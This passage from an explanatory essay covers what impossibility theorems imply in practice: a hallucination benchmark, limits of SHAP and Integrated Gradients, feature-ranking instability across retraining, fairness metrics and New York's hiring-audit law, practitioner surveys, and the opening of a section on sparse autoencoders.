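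Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It was therefore wrong on 12% of all questions. That is 57% of the 21% it did not get right, which is its hallucination rate. It still had the highest net score of any model. A model that knows little can have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest, at 8%. The net score subtracts one point for a mistake, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Someone who needs medical facts might reasonably set a much higher threshold and prefer a model that guesses less.

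These figures neither confirm nor refute the theorem, which applies to models that are still calibrated to their training text. The firm tested finished products after further training. Its rate also leaves out every question the model got right, while the theorem's bound concerns the share of all a model's statements that are false. A proper test would measure calibration and hallucination in the same model before and after further training, on facts whose frequency in the training text is known.

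The figures are evidence against the popular belief that theorems prove frequent hallucination is unavoidable. One leading model's rate of 4% shows that, at least on this test, developers can teach a model to decline nearly all the questions it would otherwise get wrong. The wide range of rates among leading models also suggests that developers' choices matter a lot. It doesn't show that grading explains those choices, because the companies' training methods differ in many other ways.

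Some of the grading has changed. Artificial Analysis launched its test in November 2025, two months after Kalai and colleagues' paper, although the timing alone doesn't show that the paper prompted it. At first only four of 40 models had more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now bases 10% of a model's overall score on accuracy in this test and another 5% on avoiding hallucination. With these weights, a model that gets 60% of the questions right and declines the rest would gain from an extra guess only if it were more than about 56% likely to be correct. But another 10% of the overall score comes from HLE-Diamond, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning that counts only right answers, so a wrong guess there scores no worse than declining to answer.

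## The view that a theorem calls for narrower questions: feature attribution

Feature attribution has no agreed equivalent of differential privacy, which replaced one broad promise with another that any database can use. People who use a model often want to know which features were important to a prediction, such as whether an applicant's income or credit history did more to lower a loan score. Attribution methods give each feature a number. A theorem from 2022 shows that the numbers from two popular methods can fail to reveal how a model responds to a feature, and one from 2026 shows that rankings based on such numbers can change when someone retrains the model. Some researchers have concluded that "importance" is too vague and that people should ask narrower questions, such as whether the score would rise if the applicant's income did.

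### Scores that add up

SHAP, the attribution method scientists use most, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. It fixes the features at their actual values one at a time and records how much each step changes the expected output. Features not yet fixed take random values from a reference set, usually the training data. A feature's score is its average effect over all possible orders of fixing the features.

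Integrated Gradients starts from a single baseline input, such as an all-black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input. A feature's score is the change in its value multiplied by the model's average slope in that feature along that line.

Both methods have a property called completeness, which means that the scores for an input *x* account for the whole difference from the baseline:

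sum of scores = *f*(*x*) − average output over the baseline

If a loan model gives an applicant 0.7 and the average applicant 0.4, the applicant's feature scores add up to 0.3. Both methods also have linearity, which here means that if a model computes a separate amount from each feature and adds the amounts up, each feature must get the score it would get if its part were the whole model.

Researchers recommended these properties because they hold for every model and dataset. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey that compares methods by their axioms, notes that completeness is a theorem about Integrated Gradients and doesn't depend on the data. An older method reports the model's slope at the input, which describes the model's behavior only near that input. Methods with a baseline seemed more reliable, and people began to draw practical conclusions from them. In 2021, for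 example, Ruishan Liu and colleagues studied the eligibility rules of cancer trials and took a Shapley value (the quantity SHAP computes) close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on their measure of survival.

### The same score for opposite behaviour

With a single feature and a baseline of 0, completeness determines the score entirely. It has to be the output at the input minus the output at 0. Three models show how little this can reveal about what happens near an input of 1:

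| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(*u*) = *u* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| *g*(*u*) = 3*u* − 2*u*² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| *k*(*u*) = *u* − *u*² | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |

The first two models have the same attribution, but at *u* = 1 the output of *f* is rising and that of *g* is falling. Integrated Gradients does not distinguish them because the slope of *g*, which goes from 3 to −1, averages 1. The third model has an attribution of zero although its output falls as the feature increases, so a zero score does not mean that the feature has no effect.

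Models can also agree near the input but have different attributions. A model that equals *u* above 0.5 but outputs 5 at *u* = 0 behaves exactly like *f* near *u* = 1, yet its attribution there is −4.

Each of these scores correctly gives the difference between the output at this input and the output at the baseline. The mistake is to use it to predict what would happen if the feature changed a little.

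Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret had proved a related result in 2019. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their response consists of flat pieces joined at the edges. They showed that no complete method can base its scores for these networks only on the weights of the piece that contains the input, though one might want it to. For example, *f* has the same slope everywhere, but completeness requires a score of 1 at *u* = 1 and 2 at *u* = 2.

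### No better than a coin toss

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned such examples into a general theorem. They imagine a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds to a feature near the input, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the chance that the user correctly answers "rising" when the model is rising, and sensitivity is the chance that the user correctly answers "falling" when it is falling. Each is measured on the least favourable model that fits the description. For any method that is complete and linear, and any rule the user might follow,

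sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "falling" achieves 1 + 0, so the user cannot be sure of doing better than someone who ignores the attribution.

The example of *f* and *g* shows why. Suppose a user who sees an attribution of 1 answers "falling" with probability *h*. The user is then right about *g* with probability *h* and about *f* with probability 1 − *h*. These probabilities add up to 1, and the least favourable models can only lower the total.

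The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain both kinds of local behaviour, continued elsewhere by a few linear pieces. One can then change the model far from the input until the baseline average produces any desired attribution, while leaving the model's behaviour in the neighbourhood unchanged. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough for this, and limiting how steep they can be does not remove the problem. Linear models are too inflexible, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

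Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any two behaviours a user wants to tell apart, there are models that differ in exactly that way and share an attribution. This is a stronger result than showing that some pair of models shares an attribution, which would be unremarkable because any short summary of a complicated model will be the same for some pairs.

This is still a worst-case claim, but failures can be common even among simple models. One example uses the curves *ax*² − *x*, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.6. At *x* = 1, the curve is rising if *a* is above 0.5, but the attribution is positive only if *a* is above 2.5. The attribution therefore has the wrong sign for about 30% of these curves. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a similar result for higher powers of *x*.

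### Tests on trained networks

The theorem leaves open whether training on real data produces the awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five datasets were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images. One task was recourse, which here meant deciding whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. The other was deciding whether the output was sensitive to a feature at all, as one might ask about a watermark on an X-ray. They found the right answers by changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and running the model on the altered inputs.

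SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain slopes, and two methods that average or fit slopes over a small neighbourhood, did much better on some of the tables. On the images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were so simple that the slope at one point was informative about nearby points.

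The results for tabular data are more telling than those for images. For images, the researchers treated each pixel as a feature, and few people want to know what one pixel does. They also had to approximate SHAP by blocking out groups of pixels. Both tasks concern small changes, which favours methods that measure only small changes, although people do use SHAP and Integrated Gradients for such tasks. The networks were small by current standards, so the tests don't show how well the methods work on large ones. But the results make it hard to dismiss the theorem as applying only to contrived models.

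### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise people to state exactly what they want to know and then query the model. Someone who wants to know whether a higher income would improve a loan score can raise the income in the application and run the model again.

They also calculated what this costs for the question of whether a model responds to a feature at all. Suppose that the output changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in the feature, and the user wants to detect a response of size *ε* to a change of up to *δ*. The user tries *n* random changes and concludes that the model is sensitive if any of them moves the output enough. This test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

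1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))^*n*

With *L* = 1, *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, the part in the inner brackets is 0.6, so five queries are enough for a sensitivity of 92%.

The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, with the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a test needs roughly 20,000 evaluations for a sensitivity above 90%. They show that no test can do much better in the worst case. Faster ways of searching for influential parts of an image exist, but nobody has proved which questions they answer reliably.

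Direct queries also require access to the model, which a loan applicant rarely has. Their answers are guaranteed only if there is a known limit on how sharply the model's output can change, and they cover only the range of input changes the user chose. A user who doesn't yet know what to ask doesn't get the overview of the model that attribution methods seemed to provide.

### Can the model do without a feature?

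Sometimes an attribution method can answer a narrow question after a small repair. Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a whole dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) found that this isn't safe, because a feature can have a SHAP value of zero for every real data point even though the model depends on it.

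Their example has data arranged in a ring, but four equally common data points are enough. In this table, each point has a horizontal and vertical position, and each entry is the model's output. Brackets mark combinations of positions that never occur in the data.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (3) | 0 | (−3) |
| Middle | −1 | (0) | 1 |
| Bottom | (3) | 0 | (−3) |

Horizontal position matters, since in the middle row it determines whether the output is −1 or 1. Its SHAP value for the point on the right is the average of its contributions under the two orders in which the positions can be fixed. If SHAP fixes the horizontal position first, the vertical position is still random, with a probability of one half for "middle" and one quarter each for "top" and "bottom". The −3s in the corners then lower the expected output from 0 to −1, a contribution of −1. If SHAP fixes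 the vertical position first, the expected output stays at 0, and fixing the horizontal position raises it to 1, a contribution of 1. The SHAP value is therefore zero. The same happens on the left with the signs reversed, and the value is also zero for the other two points.

The corner outputs hide the model's dependence on horizontal position, and the ordinary average includes no SHAP values computed at the corners. Bhattacharjee and colleagues fix this by shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values, so that every combination can occur. In the example, this raises the average absolute SHAP value for horizontal position from 0 to 0.5. They prove that if a feature's average is small after shuffling, discarding the feature has little effect on the output. The proof also covers KernelSHAP, the usual program for approximating SHAP values, regardless of how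 accurate its approximation is.

The guarantee is useful in only one direction. A large average may come entirely from combinations that never occur, so it does not show that the model needs the feature for real data. This limitation is acceptable when the goal is to remove useless features, because keeping one too many does little harm, but not when the goal is to list what matters in nature.

### What kind of answer an explanation is

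*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) makes the general case for narrower questions. It compares an explanation to a statistic such as an average, which summarises something complicated in a few numbers. A statistic is useful only if people know which question it answers, and many scientists misinterpret even well-understood ones, such as *p*-values. Attribution methods are all said to measure which features are important, but they often give very different results for the same prediction, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

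Bordt and colleagues view counterfactual explanations more favorably. These describe a change to the input that would have led to a different decision, such as "with an income of $45,000, you would have got the loan". The meaning of such an explanation is at least clear.

A clear answer can still give the user little information. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a user learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that was possible before. If the model can be arbitrarily complicated, the counterfactuals that search programs find in practice are uninformative. The applicant learns that the model would approve the loan at an income of exactly $45,000, but it might refuse again at $45,100. A counterfactual would be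 informative if it were certain to be the *nearest* input with a different decision, because every closer input would then get the original decision. Practical search programs don't guarantee this.

SHAP fails the same test for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values at an input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with it. A deep enough tree can isolate any other inputs in tiny boxes and give them any predictions without changing the SHAP values. No finite number of explanations fixes this. Slopes are uninformative too unless something limits how fast they can change, which qualifies the good results for slopes in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments.

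SHAP becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, because a tree with *K* levels of splits can divide its inputs into at most 2^*K* boxes, each with a single output. Günther and colleagues therefore recommend that people who provide explanations also say how complex the model is. The recommendation is sensible, but the guarantee may be weak in practice, because a common type of model adds up a hundred trees with six levels each, which is equivalent to a single tree of up to 600 levels.

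Günther and colleagues' test is also very strict, in the same way as the no-free-lunch theorems. It counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. By that standard, a user who has seen a thousand of a deep tree's predictions has learned nothing about the next one, although anyone would be willing to guess it. They leave weaker, probabilistic conclusions to future work.

These three papers share an author, Ulrike von Luxburg of the University of Tübingen, so they are better evidence of one group's programme than of a general change of direction. There are signs of the same approach elsewhere, as in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which sorts methods by questions such as what it means for a feature to be absent and what the input is compared with, and offers a checklist for reporting these choices. All of this is reframing, because researchers still use the methods but state more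 carefully what they measure.

### Rankings that change with retraining

The second theorem concerns a different weakness, and it applies even to scores that describe each model perfectly. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance. They want a ranking to be:

- Faithful: if a feature has a higher score than another in the model, it ranks higher.
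- Stable: the ranking stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed.
- Complete: for any two features, one ranks above the other. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP scores.)

They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining sometimes reverses the scores of two features. Suppose a lender's data include income and the ratio of debt to income, which carry much the same information. One training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces an equally accurate model that relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of the two above the other, say income above the ratio. If the ranking is stable, it also puts income above the ratio for the second model. But a faithful ranking of the second model puts the ratio above income, which is a contradiction.

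The proof takes four lines, and Caraker and colleagues also checked it by computer. It depends mostly on the premise that retraining can reverse the order of two features. This premise holds when the features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, because each is then equally likely to rank higher. Correlation alone is not enough. In one set of loan records, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important in the models, and the order never changed. In a set of breast cancer measurements, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order differed between models 48% of the time, almost as often as possible.

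Caraker and colleagues describe the earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is wrong, because SHAP has both properties. The earlier theorem shows that an attribution may not reveal how a given model behaves, while the later one shows that the next model may have a different attribution.

### Instability in 77 datasets

To see how often the problem occurs, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, using a popular program that builds decision trees in sequence. They called a dataset unstable if, for any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, the less common order appeared in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

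A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair, so the figure doesn't mean that two thirds of published rankings are mostly wrong. Large datasets do so badly partly because they contain many more pairs. Caraker and colleagues consider the figure a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will miss many pairs that are only just unstable. But it could also be too high. By their own calculation, a pair that truly reverses in only 5% of models would be classed as unstable 7.5% of the time, so a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs has many chances to be counted by mistake.

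The share of unstable pairs depends somewhat on the training settings, ranging from 50% to 75% on eight of the datasets. On the breast cancer data, 87% of all pairs were unstable for neural networks, compared with 37% for trees. Random error in estimating the SHAP values could explain only a small part of the networks' instability, since repeating the calculation on a single network made just 11% of pairs unstable.

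### Averaging and admitting ties

Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models with different seeds, averaging each feature's importance scores, and reporting two features as tied when the average difference between their scores is too small compared with how much it varies across the models. This changes only the explanation, not the model in use.

Averaging works well for most pairs. In one experiment on artificial data, reversals within groups of correlated features fell below 1% with 25 models, and in another they fell from 16–19% to 3–4%. The least stable pairs require more models. In the breast cancer data, averages of 25 models still put perimeter and area in different orders 30% of the time. The researchers report no reversals with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so they may have been comparing the same average with itself. Their formula suggests that reducing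 reversals to 5% takes about 120 models.

The most obvious drawback is that the ranking is incomplete, because tied features have no order. This seems a small loss, since a single model would have ordered them more or less by chance. A tie may also mean only that there were too few models to detect a real difference, so it doesn't prove that two features matter equally.

Giving up faithfulness to the particular model is more serious. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five related kinds of income, and found that 43% of the rejected applicants would get a different main reason for rejection from at least one of 25 models. Averaging across the models gave every applicant a stable reason, but only one model makes the decision. If that model relies almost entirely on salary while many of the others rely on bonuses, the explanation "salary and bonus" is stable but misdescribes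 why this applicant was rejected. Caraker and colleagues distinguish explaining one model from explaining what models of its kind tend to learn. For someone debugging the model in use, they suggest reporting that model's own scores with a warning about instability.

Averaging also does not solve the problem shown by the first theorem. At *u* = 1, the models *f* and *g* have an average attribution of 1, but their slopes are 1 and −1, which average to zero.

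### Where attributions are still useful

Günther and colleagues write that, despite their results, explanations can be "a useful heuristic" for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. They see a problem in high-risk uses, where people expect explanations to be reliable.

Philosophers have defended the methods in more detail. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it was trained on, and defends explanations as a tool for scientific discovery against objections about approximation, fidelity and confirmation bias. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) responds to critics who say that such explanations match the model's actual reasoning only by chance, and give doctors who rely on them only a false sense of understanding. Some of these critics also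 think that explanations could make medicine less safe.

The strength of the defence depends on which kind of understanding people want. Someone debugging a single model can ignore the theorem about retraining, because they care only about that model. They can also check a lead quickly. If the scores point to a watermark on an X-ray, they can erase the watermark and run the model again, losing only a few minutes if the lead is false. But a score near zero gives them nothing to check, and the model may still rely on that feature. The defence is therefore much stronger when attributions are used to find features the model might rely on than when they are used to rule features out.

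Even if attribution scores are used only to pick out features to investigate, they have to do better than a random list. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients mostly did not, at least for questions about small changes to the input. Those experiments used ordinary trained networks, so they can't be dismissed on the grounds that the theorem is only a worst-case claim. A defender could reasonably reply that developers often have a different question, such as why this output is so far from the average, and that completeness makes the scores a natural answer to it.

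Scientists who want to learn about the world, by contrast, may not care exactly how one model responds to a feature, but they care a great deal whether an equally accurate model would have pointed to a different gene or measurement. They can usually retrain the model several times easily, treat correlated features as a group, and test the best candidates in an experiment. Attributions used only to choose the next experiment can be wrong fairly often and still be useful.

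The defence is weakest when nobody will check the explanation before acting on it. A rejected applicant who spends a year raising the feature with the highest score may find that the change lowered their chance of approval. A lender could avoid this by first running the model on the application with that feature raised, which takes only a few queries for one or two features.

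## Whether practice outside research papers changed

Employers, lenders and data scientists can ignore a theorem without leaving a trace in the research literature, so most evidence about what they do comes from asking them. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of how companies handle fairness, explanation and related concerns. Of these, 106 used interviews, while only three observed people in their workplaces and two ran controlled experiments. People may describe their work as more careful than it is, so reports of improvement deserve some caution.

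### Fairness testing in companies

Studies from before 2022 consistently found that people in industry knew little about fairness toolkits, software packages such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Since 2023, many have said in interviews that they use these toolkits and that their teams routinely test for fairness. The change came at least six years after the theorems about risk scores. Deng and colleagues link the growing awareness of fairness issues to company policies, public discussion and regulation.

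The toolkits offer a choice of criteria. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, report that researchers have proposed 109 fairness metrics, more than 20 of them in wide use. Experts tend to pick popular metrics that are easy to calculate, or reuse whatever their organisation used last time, and often apply the same metric to every feature. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, similarly writes that the standard practice is to choose one metric, calculate one number and compare it with a fixed threshold.

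Deliberately relying on one criterion would be a reasonable response to the theorems, but it requires understanding how the metrics differ. Four interview studies between 2021 and 2025 found that people who wanted to use the toolkits often lacked that understanding. In 2023 Balayn and colleagues found that many people ran every metric in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then tried to justify the model with the ones they picked. Gultchin and colleagues had worried about this. Someone who doesn't know that two metrics can conflict still chooses between them by deciding which to report.

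### Selection rates in hiring rules

Under the "four-fifths rule" in American employment guidelines, federal agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if an employer's selection rate for a racial, ethnic or sex group is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, calls this a rule of thumb. Employers have used the guidelines for nearly 50 years, according to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), so the rule is much older than the theorems about risk scores.

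New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, uses the same comparison. Employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if they publish a summary of an audit done within the past year. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain that the auditor must divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

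A good ratio can also hide a large difference in how a tool treats qualified people, as in this invented example:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Qualified applicants the tool selects | 45 | 20 |
| Unqualified applicants the tool selects | 5 | 20 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of selection for a qualified applicant | 90% | 40% |

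The ratio of the selection rates is 0.8, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, although a qualified man is more than twice as likely to be selected as a qualified woman.

Selection rates are practical to use because an employer knows whom a tool selected. It seldom learns how the rejected applicants would have performed, so it usually cannot calculate error rates. A New York audit requires neither error rates nor predictive value, so the conflict between them never comes up. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that the audits measure only one type of bias and cover only race and gender.

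Even this limited requirement has been hard to enforce. Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits after hundreds of hours of searching, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, much of it automated. Employers without a published audit may still be complying with the law, because they have a lot of freedom to decide whether it covers their tools. But New York State's comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

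The federal guidelines may now be withdrawn for reasons unrelated to statistics. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive rules on employee selection, with a final decision projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Daily Report notes that employers could still be liable for practices with a disparate impact.

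### What people choose when someone asks them

The criterion in the hiring rules was the least popular one when Luo and colleagues asked people without AI expertise to assess a credit-scoring model. They recruited 30 people for individual sessions of nearly two hours. Participants picked the features on which the model should not discriminate, chose a fairness metric for each, and set the largest deviation from perfect fairness they would accept. The analysis covers 26 of them, because the other four cared about what information the model should use rather than whether its results were fair. These 26 produced 128 pairings of a feature with a metric:

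| Metric | What it requires | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | The result stays the same if only this feature changes | 31 |
| Custom | The participant's own definition | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | Qualified people have the same chance in each group | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | Selection rates are equal among people who are alike in relevant ways | 18 |
| Consistency | Similar people get similar results | 18 |
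| Equalized odds | Both error rates are equal across groups | 10 |
| Demographic parity | Selection rates are equal across groups | 0 |

Twenty of the 26 used different metrics for different features. Their tolerances were also strict. For example, those who chose equalized odds for foreign workers accepted an average deviation of 3.2%, while the four-fifths rule allows 20%.

Most of the custom definitions combined existing metrics, so the theorems might have mattered here. The researchers warned participants that metrics can conflict, but only in the last task, after the participants had made their choices. One participant thought that meeting one of two metrics would also meet the other. The participants, a small and mostly young group with no loan at stake, wanted more kinds of fairness than the hiring rules require, but the study doesn't show that a lender could provide them all at once.

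### A standard correction on eight datasets

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested a Fairlearn program that adjusts a finished model's decisions by giving each group its own cutoffs. Each test applied one criterion, either equal selection rates or equal error rates. There were eight evaluations, each with two or three models, and two of the evaluations used the same data.

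The correction for selection rates reduced the gap in those rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5. Four of the five failures with large gaps came from very small groups. The COMPAS test data, for example, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and the measure compares the most and least selected groups whatever their size. Without groups of fewer than 30 people, the correction helped in 13 of the 14 cases. The gap for one of the COMPAS models then fell from 38.5 points to 18.7, still well above the 10 points that researchers often treat as acceptable.

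A correction can also improve a fairness measure without helping anyone. In data from the lender Lending Club, one model flagged people in the lowest income group as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as people in the highest. The corrected model flagged the two groups almost equally, but it did so by flagging about 40% of people at every income level, when only 20% defaulted. A company that tracked only the ratio would still record a success. Part of the increase in flagging may come from the program's other settings, which Narla did not test separately.

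These tests show what the software does to a dataset, not how many companies use it or what happens afterwards. The same is true of most recent research that mentions COMPAS, which has become a standard dataset for testing fairness methods. It is much harder to establish whether the theorem changed the COMPAS score or how judges use it. Deng and colleagues left out studies that dealt only with the public sector, so their review cannot settle this question.

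The makers of a risk score could have taken the theorem into account and still left the score unchanged, because no redesign could have satisfied both sides of the COMPAS dispute. An effect would be clearer if a vendor published error rates for each group alongside calibration, or if a court told its judges which kind of fairness the score lacks.

### What people do with SHAP and LIME

LIME, the best-known alternative to SHAP, makes small changes to an input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used such explanation methods in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One participant described two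 explanations that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy counted towards or against refusing a loan. The participant would have trusted the model's prediction only if the bankruptcy counted towards refusal.

In a second study, 25 people, about half of them from universities, compared pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on the COMPAS data. When they thought two explanations disagreed, they said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and a simpler method based on slopes 7% of the time. In about a third of their reasons, they cited the method's theory or how recent it was, and in another third they said the explanation matched their intuition. One person preferred Integrated Gradients to another method because it was more rigorous "based on the paper and axioms". Later that year, Bilodeau and colleagues used two of those axioms as the assumptions of their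 impossibility theorem.

Fourteen of the participants had come across such disagreements in their own work. Seven settled them by personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, five had no way to settle them, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model. The paper's summary states that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, which is 12 of these 14 people.

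Krishna and colleagues' study came out before the theorem, so it describes earlier practice. Newer studies give no sign that people have stopped using feature attribution. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts in natural language processing. Eight mentioned SHAP and seven mentioned LIME. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods, and 24 had used feature attribution in a recent project. The studies sampled different groups, so they can't show whether use has risen or fallen, but feature attribution is still common.

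### Why users carried on

One possible reason is that users never needed the guarantee that the theorem rules out. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 20 of the 34 people wanted to understand patterns in their data and 18 wanted to debug a model. A false lead does little harm in such work if someone checks it. About three quarters said the explanations had helped at least moderately. But 20 also wanted to increase trust in the model, and a misleading explanation can do that as well as an accurate one. Eight either did not check whether the explanation was faithful to the model or assumed that it was. Users of text software were less satisfied, and only four of the 15 said their methods met their goals.

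The fact that people use and like a method is weak evidence that it works. In 2020 Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists trusted visualisations they did not fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. A better test of the first explanation, that users need only leads, would be to count how often they change the input and rerun the model after seeing an attribution. If the explanation is right, they should do this often.

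Users may also have carried on because they had no convenient substitute. In the same survey, 18 people chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented and 16 because it was popular, while only 10 mentioned rigorous research behind it. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. It is hard to find anything as convenient as SHAP for an overview of which features matter. But for a narrow question about one feature, anyone with access to the model can query it directly, and Google's What-If Tool lets them do so without writing code. If people with such a question and access to the model still rely on SHAP, the lack of a substitute cannot be the reason.

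The third possibility is that rules and software kept the methods in use. This explanation is strong for hiring, because New York's law specifies the calculation. It is weaker for attribution, since only three of the 34 people named compliance with regulations as a goal. German practitioners have told interviewers that regulation and clients' demands shaped their requirements for explanations, but a duty to explain a model does not require using SHAP. Software probably matters more for attribution, because many people chose a method for its convenience or popularity. If a widely used library changed its default method and most users accepted the change, that would suggest they had no particular need for the old method.

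The end of the federal hiring guidelines could provide a similar test. If employers outside New York stop calculating selection ratios, the guidelines were probably their main reason for calculating them. If they continue, the reason will be harder to identify, because they may be acting out of habit or because they can still be sued.

A simpler explanation, compatible with all three, is that most users have never heard of the theorems. More than 120 of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed found that even people responsible for this kind of work often lacked the expertise or training for it. Researchers could separate ignorance from the other causes by explaining the attribution theorem to half of a group of SHAP users and comparing how the two halves investigate the same faulty model.

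## Whether proofs or failed experiments move researchers

Most people who use SHAP have probably never heard of the theorem about it, so their habits reveal little about how a proof affects someone who understands it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, are a better test. In 2025 they learned that small networks can have many equally good explanations, and that their most popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, did worse than a much simpler method at a practical task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders that year, citing experimental results as the reason.

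### What a sparse autoencoder looks for

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers called activations. A single number in a list often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more features than there are numbers in the list, so each feature corresponds to a pattern across the whole list, called a direction.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions by rewriting each activation *x* as a weighted sum:

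*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

The *d*s are learned directions and the *z*s are their strengths, which cannot be negative. In the standard version, training minimises

(reconstruction error)² + *λ* × (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The second term pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at once. The set of directions can be very large. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained some sparse autoencoders with 73,728 directions for activations of 2,304 numbers (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

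Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, and autoencoders are trained to find them without labels. This is much like finding the hidden factors behind unlabelled images, and it raises the same doubt about whether there is only one answer. Suppose a network represents "red" by the direction (1, 0) and "square" by (0, 1), so that a red square produces the activation (1, 1). An autoencoder can rebuild this activation from the two true features, with strengths that add up to 2, or learn a single "red square" direction, (0.71, 0.71), and use it with a strength of 1.41. Both are accurate, but the penalty on total strength favours the second, even though the network has no "red square" feature.

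The 2019 theorem about disentanglement does not apply directly to sparse autoencoders, because it allows factors to mix in any way, while a sparse autoencoder assumes that features add up and that few are active together. These assumptions are the kind of inductive bias that the theorem shows is necessary. But they have to suit the network, and a preference for few active features can mislead even when the features do add up, as in the red square example.

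### Many explanations of one small network

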